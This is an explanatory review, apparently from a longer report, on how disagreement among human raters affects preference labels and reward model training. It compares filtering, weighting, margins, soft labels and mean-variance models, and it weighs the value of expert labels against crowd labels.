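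These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers examined only cases where the scores differed. The classification depends heavily on content. The researchers reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, and they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. A rater who moved the slider without looking would have left the same scores. Against carelessness as the explanation, the researchers argue that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. But carelessness can vary with content too, since people may pay less attention to a greeting than to a moral question.

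To test the effect of wording, researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. They compared each rater's scores on three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. In 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. A difference this large is hard to explain as a considered judgement. Smaller differences are less clear, because one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Some raters may have seen a difference that the researcher did not, since the average scores for the two reactor prompts were 15 points apart.

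### What changes when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters reverses the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts in PluriHarms, using a score of 50 to separate harmful from safe.

They measured inconsistency by grouping prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculating for each rater:

inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within a theme / variance expected in a random group of the rater's scores

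A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores within a theme are no more alike than scores picked at random. The researchers split raters at the median ratio and repeatedly drew five raters per prompt from each half and from the whole group. The more consistent half produced a different majority label from the whole group for 17 prompts, and the less consistent half did so for 11.

The paper does not show how these counts lead to 18.6 percent. Their total, 28, is 18.6 percent of about 150 prompts, while 17 alone is 18.6 percent of about 91. If the analysis covered about 150 prompts, removing the inconsistent raters would have changed only about 11 percent of the labels. The published figure is therefore uncertain, but the 17 changed labels still show that the choice of raters matters.

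The ratio also measures something different from test-retest consistency. Suppose two raters score ten prompts about weapons and ten about gossip. The strict rater gives every weapons prompt 100 and every gossip prompt 0, so the scores within each theme are identical and the ratio is 0. The lenient rater gives 100 to the five most dangerous weapons prompts and 0 to everything else, so the ratio for weapons is above 1. Yet both raters follow a clear rule and might give the same scores next week.

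The more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgements bias the labels towards leniency. Some of the link between consistency and harm scores may come from the measure itself. In the example, the lenient rater looks inconsistent because the boundary between harmful and safe falls inside a theme. Filtering by the ratio could then remove raters who apply a different standard as well as those who apply none. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

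### Asking the same people three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a direct test-retest check. People judged pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. One response in each pair drew on stored information about the person, and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

The raters preferred the same response as before in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0 percent). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases where they had originally called one response "much" better (73.9 percent), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly" better (58.6 percent).

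The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 57 to 77 percent for overall consistency and about 41 to 75 percent for slight preferences. If strong and slight preferences were equally stable, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six. The real uncertainty is greater, because ten people supplied all the answers and one unusually inconsistent person could shift the result.

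The 58.6 percent figure is also somewhat further from random than it looks. Participants could answer "about the same", and switching to that answer evidently counted as failing to choose the same side. Ties made up 18 percent of the judgements in the main data, and a person answering at random with that share of ties would repeat the original side only about 41 percent of the time.

Strong preferences are plausibly more stable, and the results suggest that they are. The researchers relied on this when they tested their reward model only on strong preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgements. But the experiment can't show how stable preferences are in ordinary crowd work, where raters judge other people's questions. Comparing its results with the 72.6 percent agreement among InstructGPT's raters also can't show how much disagreement reflects lasting taste, because stability and agreement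 would have to be measured on the same items.

### Several acceptable answers

A rater may also switch preferences, or disagree with a colleague, because both responses are good enough. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had raters mark each response as acceptable or not, with a short reason, instead of picking a winner. Twenty participants in Malaysia judged responses to 107 prompts about contested local questions, with three responses and three participants per prompt. For example, a response about when Malaysia became independent could correctly give 1957 for the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, when Malaysia itself was formed.

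For 85 of the 107 prompts (79 percent), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. A method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the others, even though most participants accepted them too. In one case, all three participants accepted pragmatic advice about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

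The 79 percent figure is weak evidence of wide agreement that several answers are valid, because chance could produce about the same figure. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65 percent. If each had accepted responses independently and at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more responses that a majority accepted. A stricter test gives a similar result, with all three participants accepting at least two of the same responses in 23 prompts, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

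The participants' written reasons make it unlikely that they were ticking boxes at random. They found more than one answer acceptable in 70 percent of their judgements, where a forced choice would have recorded a single winner each time. But someone who accepts two responses may still prefer one of them, so a preference label can carry information that acceptability ratings miss. Chua and colleagues selected value-laden topics and asked for responses with different stances, so the results don't show how often ordinary prompts have several acceptable answers.

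### Noise or information

Raters disagree partly because their demographic backgrounds differ, but their experience with a topic or opinions about it can matter more. Researchers long treated disagreement mainly as a fault in the data, and took the average or majority as the truth. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that this confuses two meanings of "bias". A rater whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but that doesn't make the rater prejudiced or wrong. For example, someone from the community that a post insults may recognise the insult when most raters do not, and then the average is the less accurate judgement.

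Missing context also produces reasonable disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that the same outfit had the features the code prohibited. The participants seem to have considered what would happen to the wearer. Raters who aren't told what their labels are for may each imagine a different consequence.

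Xu and colleagues argue that preserving legitimate disagreement is valuable in itself, whether or not it improves a model's performance. People affected by a chatbot hold different values, and a single label hides this. Xu and colleagues recognise that some situations require one decision, and point to courts, which issue a binding judgment by majority vote but also publish the dissenting opinions.

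Some of the dissent in a dataset is not worth preserving. In one language task, 100 people judged whether the statement that technological advances generally come in waves implies that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two said yes, 17 said the first statement did not settle it, and one said it contradicted the second. The 17 have a good argument, because "generally" allows exceptions. The single answer of "contradiction" is much harder to defend and may be a slip. Keeping every vote would treat that answer as another perspective, but keeping only the majority answer would discard the 17 as well.

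Supporters of preserving disagreement accept that it is hard to separate genuine variation from error. Fleisig and colleagues say that their approach will have limited use unless researchers find ways to maintain quality without relying on agreement. They recommend control items so clear that no reasonable person could disagree about them. Xu and colleagues concede that the separation remains hard even when raters explain their answers.

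Storing individual votes is safer than storing only their average, because a developer can exclude a careless rater later but can't recover individual votes from an average. Training on all the votes as though they were equally informative requires further evidence. Control items provide some of it, but an attentive rater can pass them all and still have no settled view on the difficult items.

Repeating items can help measure each rater's consistency at modest cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent adds 250 dollars to a 5,000-dollar budget. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough for a reliable estimate, which is optimistic. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true consistency is 70 percent could easily score from 50 to 90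 percent.

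## How is per-item agreement used in training?

After a developer removes careless and inconsistent raters, the votes on many items will still be split. Suppose five raters compare two explanations of why bread rises, and four prefer the short one, A, to the long one, B. The developer can discard the pair, record a win for A, or train on the 4–1 split. The table lists the main methods, roughly in order of how much information about the vote they keep. Its last column gives the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B that minimizes the loss on this pair alone.

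| Method | What the pair contributes | Best score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity filter | Nothing | none |
| Majority label | A win for A | unlimited |
| Spread filter | A win for A, if the votes are close enough | unlimited |
| Weighting by agreement | A win for A at 60 percent strength | unlimited |
| Margin | A win for A with an extra lead of 0.6 | unlimited |
| Soft label | A share of 0.8 for A | 1.39 |
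| Mean and variance | A share of 0.8 for A, and a spread for each response | depends on the spreads |

### Filters and majority labels

A unanimity filter keeps only the items on which every rater gave the same answer, so it drops the bread pair. The retention rate, the share of items kept, depends on the number of raters as well as on the items. If 80 percent of all raters would choose A in every pair, the filter keeps 68 percent of the pairs with two raters, 52 percent with three and 33 percent with five. A developer who pays for more votes on the same pairs therefore discards more of them. Requiring only four matching votes out of five raises the rate to 74 percent.

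Some pairs survive the filter only because the raters who voted happened to agree. In the mixed dataset described earlier, where raters are unanimous on 36 percent of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest, one in ten of the pairs that survive a five-vote filter is an evenly divided one.

Majority labeling keeps every item where one response got more votes than the other. The bread pair then gets the same kind of label as a pair with a vote of five to none, and training widens the gap between the two responses' scores in both pairs.

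Wang and colleagues used a more complicated rule for HelpSteer2-Preference. Raters graded each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the pair if those grades spanned more than two points, which removed 10 percent of the pairs. They then averaged the three grades and dropped the pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Most of the rise in kappa from 0.489 to 0.878 came from the first step.

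This rule would keep the bread pair if the four raters who chose A gave similar grades, because it would drop the dissenting vote. It also keeps a pair that three raters grade −1 and two grade 1, because the three closest grades are identical, and it counts the pair as a unanimous slight preference. With only three raters, grades of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped. The rule therefore keeps a pair with 60 percent support for one side and discards a pair with 67 percent support, only because the number of raters differs.

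### Does it help to train only on agreed items?

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how agreement between raters affects reward model training, using an existing collection of 64,832 human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. From the items with more than one rater, they made four training sets of 2,000 items each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one that matched the range of agreement in the original data, and one chosen at random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen items. The model trained on the set that matched the original range learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy, while the low-agreement model did clearly worst.

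The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the models' scores and expert ratings of news summaries. The correlation is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. "Consistency" here means that a summary matches the facts in its source.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
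| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor argue that raters agree most when one summary is obviously better, so a model trained on those items may learn only superficial signs of quality. The lower scores for coherence and relevance fit this explanation. But the random set had the highest average correlation, at 0.63, compared with 0.57 for both the high-agreement and full-range sets. The experiment is good evidence against training only on contested items, but it gives little reason to select a range of agreement deliberately, especially since the random set had a similar range.

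The full-range reward model again gave the best results when the reward models were used to train a small summariser. The measure was ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the summaries.

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) collected many more votes per item. They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty crowd raters watched each pair of clips and chose the better attempt, called the two equal or said they could not tell. The majority vote decided the label. From the first round of 200 pairs, the researchers trained on the 100 with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or a random 100. A score of 1 in the table means the figure did as well as one trained directly on the task's true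 scoring rule.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 100 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random selection beat the high-agreement set on two tasks, and the difference on the third was within a standard deviation. The researchers had discarded 27 pairs that most raters could not judge, so the high- and low-agreement sets shared 27 of the remaining 173 pairs. This overlap probably made the two sets look more alike. The scores come from an early stage of training, so they don't show what the filter would do over a full run.

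Agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss's kappa, rose from about 0.1 in the first round of training to 0.45 in the last. Despite this rise, after the last round, figures trained on the crowd's labels fell behind those trained on labels that a program calculated from the true scoring rule, scoring 0.61 against 0.96 for standing. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to guide the figure once its behaviour was close to the goal.

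The Bradley-Terry loss may be part of the reason. Once a reward model has learned to separate an obvious pair, that pair hardly changes the scores any more, so adding more obvious pairs teaches it little. In both experiments, the high-agreement set had as many items as the random one, but in practice filtering by agreement would also leave the developer with fewer items.

### Weights and margins

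Instead of deleting a contested pair, a developer can give it less weight. One simple weight is the difference between the two sides' shares of the vote, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the bread pair:

Loss = −w log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

An evenly divided pair has a weight of 0 and a unanimous pair has a weight of 1. The weight changes how strongly a pair affects the scores, but any update still raises the score of the response most raters preferred relative to the other. With enough training on such a pair alone, the gap between the two scores would grow without limit, as it would with an unweighted majority label.

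Wang and colleagues tried a similar loss, with weights of 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, a model trained with this loss scored 92.7, compared with 91.5 for one trained with the ordinary loss. When both started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness scores, the weighted version scored 93.7 and the ordinary one 92.7. These gains are small, given a sampling error of about half a point on each score. They also come from weighting by how strongly raters preferred a response, rather than by how many raters preferred it.

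A margin uses the vote in another way, by making the chosen response win by an extra amount m:

Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, calculate the margin from the vote. If k of n votes go to A:

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

This gives 0.6 for the bread pair, 1 for a unanimous pair and 0 for an even split. Suppose the reward model already has a gap of 1.39 on the bread pair. The ordinary loss still pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.20, and the margin raises this to 0.31. The method strengthens the push on pairs that raters agree on, so contested pairs have less influence by comparison. Padmakumar and colleagues call it regularisation, a term for techniques that restrain a model, although it never weakens the push on a contested pair.

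A margin also changes how score gaps relate to rater preferences. Suppose a model sees many pairs like the bread pair, each with one human label and a margin of 0.6, and 80 percent of the labels favour the short answer. The best score gap is then about 1.81, compared with 1.39 without the margin. A gap of 1.81 would normally correspond to 86 percent of raters preferring the short answer.

Padmakumar and colleagues had no repeated human votes for their training data, so they had Llama 3 judge each pair ten times and calculated margins from its judgments. To test the resulting reward model, they took 25 pairs from each of six datasets and asked three people to estimate how many out of ten others would prefer each response. The correlation between these estimates and the model's predictions rose from 0.734 to 0.749 on the four datasets used in training, and from 0.377 to 0.488 on the two new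 ones. It rose from 0.572 to 0.626 for prompts with several correct answers, but hardly changed for prompts with only one correct answer.

The new datasets supplied only 50 pairs, and the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.377 runs from about 0.11 to 0.59, so the improvement could be partly luck. Asking one language model the same question ten times measures how much its own answers vary, which may have little to do with how people disagree. Wang and colleagues tested margins based on how strongly human raters preferred a response. These did no better than the ordinary loss when training began from the base model, and scored only 0.3 points higher when training began from the helpfulness model.

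### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the share of votes as the training target. The loss is the one given earlier for half-votes, with A's share of the vote as the target. For the bread pair it is:

Loss = −0.8 log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.2 log σ(r(B) − r(A))

With a soft label of 0.8, training pushes on the gap between the two scores with strength 0.8 − σ(gap). This is zero at a gap of 1.39, and training narrows any larger gap. The loss equals 0.6 times the loss for a win by A plus 0.4 times the loss for a tie, so the soft label has the same effect as a weight of 0.6, plus a pull towards equal scores.

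Training on one randomly chosen vote each time a pair appears has the same average effect as training on soft labels, as *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) explains for classifiers. Soft labels make training steadier because they remove the randomness of the draw. If p is A's share of the vote, the drawn label has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the bread pair, 0.25 for an even split and zero for a unanimous vote.

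*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) compares several other ways to turn votes into a soft label, including one that applies an exponential to the vote counts. For the bread pair, that method gives e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or 0.95. The result depends on the number of raters as well as the split, so a vote of eight to two would give more than 0.99. Another method, the Dawid-Skene model, assumes that each item has one true answer and estimates how accurate each rater is. If all five raters are right 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, a vote of four to one gives A a 98 percent chance of being the true answer. The model suits factual questions, but for the bread pair it treats a preference for long explanations as a mistake.

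Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting each rater's loss by how consistently that rater answers repeated and reworded questions. If four of five raters choose A and one chooses B, A has 80 percent of the total weight when all raters count equally. Halving the weight of the rater who chose B would raise A's share to 89 percent, while halving the other four raters' weights instead would lower it to 67 percent.

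The best evidence for soft labels comes from ordinary classification. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared them with majority labels on three datasets covering sentence meaning, politeness and images. Accuracy with soft labels was the same or better on all three. The gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the raters' votes, measured by KL divergence, was 32 percent smaller on average with soft labels.

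The results for reward models are mixed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares four methods on datasets with several votes per pair. The table shows its results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. PPE is a test based on human choices between chatbot responses. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50 percent scores 0.25.

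| Training data and method | RewardBench accuracy | PPE accuracy | PPE Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority label | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| MultiPref, soft label | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, mean and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref, mean and variance with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3, majority label | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| HelpSteer3, soft label | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
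| HelpSteer3, mean and variance | 78.7% | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3, mean and variance with anchors | 83.8% | 61.4% | 0.246 |

Soft labels raised RewardBench accuracy on one dataset and lowered it on the other, but they improved the Brier score on human choices on both datasets. With majority labels, the models were so overconfident that always predicting 50 percent would have scored better.

Soft labels do not ensure that a reward model recognises contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained models on every individual vote, which gives the same average target as soft labels, and those models failed to recognise contested pairs. Vote shares based on four raters are noisy, and the text of two responses may not show clearly whether people will disagree.

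### Predicting a mean and a variance

A small gap in scores can mean two things. Most people may find the responses about equally good, or some may love a response that others dislike. The Bradley-Terry model cannot record the difference because each response has only one score. A mean-and-variance model gives each response an average score r and a standard deviation s, and assumes that raters' opinions follow a normal distribution. The probability of a vote for A is then:

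P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 much like the logistic function. For the bread pair, the fraction in brackets must equal 0.84, since Φ(0.84) is about 0.8. A gap of 1.19 between the scores fits if both standard deviations are 1, and a gap of 2.38 fits if both are 2. More votes would not show which is correct, because doubling every score and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted votes unchanged.

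*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* solves this by adding two labels to each response, which record whether its quality is above a low bar and above a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1 and response B has an average score of 0. If its standard deviation is 1, then 84 percent of opinions put it above the low bar and 16 percent above the high one. If the standard deviation is 2, the figures are 69 and 31 percent. Given both percentages, a developer can calculate the average and the standard deviation:

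s = (high bar − low bar) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = low bar + s × z₁

Here z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the shares above the low and high bars. In the experiments, the researchers created these extra labels by applying two thresholds to quality scores from an existing reward model or one of two DeepSeek models. The table above shows the DeepSeek-V4-Flash version, which had higher RewardBench accuracy than the three methods without anchors on both datasets. The version based on the existing reward model did better still on MultiPref, at 82.1 percent. The plain soft-label model trained on MultiPref predicted human choices slightly better than the DeepSeek-V4-Flash version.

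Some of the gain may come from a stronger model's judgement, which the other methods didn't have. The experiments also don't show that the predicted variance measures human disagreement, because the quality labels didn't record how much people disagreed. Without those labels, the mean-and-variance model performed about as well as the Bradley-Terry model, and its means and variances were strongly correlated.

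The differences were larger when the researchers used the reward models to train a chatbot and graded the results with another reward model. Training with the majority-label model or the plain mean-and-variance model soon made the responses worse, while training with the anchored version stayed stable. In a separate test, the researchers generated several responses to each prompt and chose the one with the highest cautious score, which is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Choosing this way gave better results than using higher estimates. A cautious score could penalise a response that a minority strongly prefers, and a test graded by a single reward model would not detect that loss.

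*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the normal distribution with a separate probability for each whole score from 1 to 9. This can represent a response that four raters would score 8 and a fifth would score 3, whereas a normal distribution would put the most weight near the average of 7. The probability that response A beats response B is the sum of the probabilities of all score pairs in which A's score is higher.

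The researchers trained this model on pairs with one recorded winner, so its training data didn't include vote counts such as four to one. Its loss moves the chosen response towards a score of 9 and the rejected one towards 1, even if one rater in five would disagree. On a test of role-playing responses, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 63.5, one with a margin scored 64.2 and the new model scored 64.3. Adding labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" raised the new model's score to 65.4. With general training data added, the four scores, in the same order, were 66.3, 67.9, 68.1 and 70.2. In both cases, most of the improvement over the margin model came from the quality labels.

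*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from image generation to turn random noise into a score. Repeating the process gives many scores for the same response, and their distribution can have several peaks. When compared with repeated human ratings, the distribution had several peaks more often for responses that raters disagreed about more. This is more direct evidence about disagreement than benchmark accuracy is. But predicting how much people disagree is difficult. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports that models rank items by disagreement roughly correctly, but underestimate the differences between them and do not separate moderate from high disagreement well.

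Reinforcement learning usually needs a single number, so a developer who predicts a whole distribution still has to summarise it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* avoids this by training several reward models and choosing them so that the share of models that prefer A matches the share of raters who do. With five equally weighted models, four would prefer the short explanation of bread and one the long one. The developer then trains a separate chatbot on each model, which preserves the minority's preference through optimisation but requires running several chatbots.

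### When the test set is filtered too

Filtering by agreement leaves items that are easier than those the reward model will score in use. If the developer applies the same filter to the test set, the measured accuracy will be higher than the model's accuracy in use.

Suppose half of the pairs are easy, with 95 percent of raters on one side, and half are hard, with 60 percent on one side. A reward model that always picks the more popular response will match a randomly chosen rater 77.5 percent of the time. Now suppose five raters label each test pair and the developer keeps only the pairs with unanimous votes. About 77 percent of the easy pairs remain, but only 9 percent of the hard ones, so hard pairs make up a tenth of the filtered test. The same model matches a new rater on 91.4 percent of these pairs. It matches the unanimous labels on 98.8 percent, because unanimous labels rarely go against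 the more popular response.

The filter also hides differences between models. A model that ranks the easy pairs correctly but the hard ones at random would score 94.9 percent on the filtered test, only about four points below the best possible model. The developer could easily mistake it for a good model, although it has learned nothing about half of the questions users ask.

Filtered test sets are common. Wang and colleagues took the 352 validation pairs for HelpSteer2-Preference from the data that remained after their exclusions. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark covering text, images and other media, dropped 15 percent of its samples because the annotators could not agree. Filtering is reasonable for a test that needs clear right answers, but a score on a filtered set does not predict how often a reward model will match users on ordinary questions. Developers can avoid this problem by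 testing on unfiltered items and reporting accuracy separately for each level of agreement. Gooding and Mansoor's test set was a random sample, so its results don't have this bias.

### More votes or more items?

With a fixed budget, each extra vote on an item means one fewer new item. For training alone, new items are usually better. Five votes on one pair affect the reward model's scores about as strongly as one vote on each of five similar pairs, but the five pairs also cover more questions and responses.

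*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) describes a related experiment on search engines. The researchers kept the total number of labels fixed and marked one relevant passage for every query, two for half of the queries, three for a third, or four for a quarter. Ranking quality fell as the number of marked passages per labelled query rose. The experiment is only loosely comparable to collecting several ratings per item for a reward model, because the extra labels marked different passages rather than repeating a judgement about the same one.

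More items help only if their labels are informative. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports almost no gain from adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set. A reward model trained on 290,000 pairs from the paper's curated collection outperformed the best earlier open model, which was several times larger. The curation combined AI systems with fewer than 20 trained annotators and cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents per human-labelled pair. This is strong evidence that careful selection matters, but it doesn't show that repeated votes are the best way to select pairs.

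Developers can also choose which pairs to label. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) reports that, for a fixed budget, labelling pairs with similar predicted scores works better than labelling pairs with very different scores. The labels in that experiment came from a synthetic judge. Human raters would probably disagree more often on pairs with similar scores, so a filter that keeps only unanimously labelled pairs may remove the ones most useful for training.

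Whether a second or third vote improves a label depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs being compared. Gooding and Mansoor cite a result from the summarisation data in which taking the most common of three answers raised agreement from 72 to 77 percent. If agreement here means how often the majority answer matches another rater's, it would be expected to rise to 78 percent when all pairs are equally contentious. It would stay at 72 percent if all the disagreement came from evenly divided pairs, because those pairs have no majority preference for extra votes to reveal.

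A developer who wants majority labels can save money by asking a third rater only when the first two disagree. This always gives the same label as asking all three. If 80 percent of raters prefer A, this method takes an average of 2.32 votes per pair. But the vote shares are slightly too extreme to use as soft labels. They average 83 percent for A because the developer stops asking after an early agreement.

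Repeated votes are most useful for testing, since single votes cannot show which items raters disagree on. A developer with 10,000 votes could use 8,000 to label training pairs once each and the other 2,000 to label 400 test pairs five times each. Accuracy on the test pairs would have a margin of error of about four points, and the developer could see whether the reward model's mistakes fall on clear pairs or contested ones.

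## Do experts label preferences differently from the crowd?

A developer who can afford extra votes could instead pay for labels from experts such as doctors, lawyers or professional writers. To decide whether this is worthwhile, the developer needs to know whether experts agree with one another more than crowd raters do, whether they choose different responses, and whether their labels train a better reward model. The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. Suppose two replies recommend different doses of a painkiller, and the wrong one sounds more confident. If 90 percent of crowd raters pick the confident reply, two randomly chosen crowd raters agree 82 percent of the time. If 80 percent of pharmacists pick the correct reply, two pharmacists agree 68 percent of the time. The developer should prefer the pharmacists' labels even though pharmacists agree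 less often.

### OpenAI's raters and researchers

Some of the best-known agreement figures come from two OpenAI projects, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) and InstructGPT, but neither compared subject experts with a crowd. In the first, the researchers trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and also labelled some of the pairs themselves.

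| Who is compared | Summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with one another | 72–73% | 72.6% (screened), 77.3% (unscreened) |
| Researchers with one another | 73% | no figure |
| Raters with researchers | 73–77% | no figure |

Ouyang and colleagues quote the researchers' 73 percent from 2020 beside their own results, but it comes from a different task.

On one set of summaries, raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points respectively, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 77 percent also partly reflects how the raters were trained and selected. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and two labelling companies, gave them paid training in which they sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and kept only those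 who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters closely because an earlier project had produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers thought fairly poor. Their figures show that contractors can learn to apply a researcher's standard, but they don't show that the two groups would have agreed without training.

Most of these raters were therefore screened contractors, and neither they nor the researchers were subject experts. The researchers had decided what counts as a good summary, but judging a summary of a post about a first date at the beach takes no professional knowledge.

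The difficulty of the pairs affected agreement far more than who judged them. The researchers agreed with one another about 65 percent of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80 percent when one was a person's own summary of the post. Experts who judge easy pairs can therefore appear more consistent than crowd raters who judge hard ones. Agreement rose to about 95 percent when the researchers discussed the pairs, but their answers were then no longer independent.

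When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common of three ordinary raters' answers, the labels' agreement with the researchers' choices also rose, from 72 to 77 percent. Gooding and Mansoor cite this increase.

### Two crowd raters and two experts on every pair

To compare experts with crowd raters fairly, a researcher needs both groups to label the same items. Miranda and colleagues collected such labels in 2024 for MultiPref, in which two crowd raters and two experts labeled each of 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* describes an expert in this dataset as someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field. A degree in biology helps a rater spot a false claim about cells, but it may not help them judge length or layout, which accounted for many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref.

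Miranda and colleagues assumed that raters within a group do not vary, and left the question to later work. Jha (2026) tested this assumption in *Whose Gold?* and found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of the pairs. Jha counted a tie as a separate answer, so the figure is not comparable with OpenAI's. Even so, two people choosing at random among three equally likely answers would disagree only 67 percent of the time.

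Jha doesn't report how often the crowd raters agreed with each other overall, but the other counts give a rough upper limit. Both groups were internally unanimous on 27.6 percent of the pairs, so the crowd raters agreed on about 55 percent of the pairs where the experts agreed. If the crowd raters were more likely to agree on those pairs than on the rest, their overall rate was at most about 5 points above the experts' rate, and may have been below it. Hiring people with relevant degrees did not produce consistent labels, though these counts don't show which group was more consistent.

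Jha compared the groups' choices on the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. The groups gave different answers on 23.6 percent of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent. Two groups with identical preferences could produce the second figure, so it isn't clear evidence that experts and the crowd differ. Suppose that in every pair, 80 percent of experts and 80 percent of crowd raters would choose response A, with no ties. Two experts would then both choose A 64 percent of the time and both choose B 4 percent of the time, as would two crowd raters. Among the pairs where each group is unanimous, the groups would choose opposite winners 11 percent of the time.

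A fairer test would shuffle the four labels on each pair between the two groups and count the reversals again. If the real groups disagreed more than the shuffled ones, the extra disagreement would reflect who the raters were. Jha does not report this comparison. Outside the unanimous pairs, the results depend heavily on how ties between two raters are broken. Across the whole dataset, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 percent depending on the tie-breaking rule.

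MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, has votes both from the researchers who wrote it and from experts they recruited. On 246 comparable items, these two skilled groups chose opposite winners 8.5 percent of the time, almost the same rate as between MultiPref's experts and crowd. The two datasets contain different items, but a reversal rate of this size can clearly occur between two skilled groups as well as between experts and lay people.

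The win rates of the six chatbots in MultiPref offer better evidence of a real difference. Switching from the experts' labels to the crowd's changed these rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. If the six appeared equally often, each took part in about 3,500 comparisons, and chance alone would typically change a win rate by about 1 point. The groups therefore probably have somewhat different tastes, but the difference is small and did not change the ranking of the six chatbots. With ten chatbots spread evenly over the same range of win rates, Jha estimates an 86 percent chance that at least one would change rank.

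### When an answer can be checked

Expertise should matter most when one response contains an error that ordinary readers can't see. A crowd rater can tell which of two explanations of a tenancy agreement is clearer, but a lawyer may notice that the clearer one relies on a repealed law. A fluent medical answer can leave out a dangerous drug interaction. Developers can often test two programs to find out which works without asking raters, though an experienced programmer may still help judge whether a working program is safe or easy to maintain.

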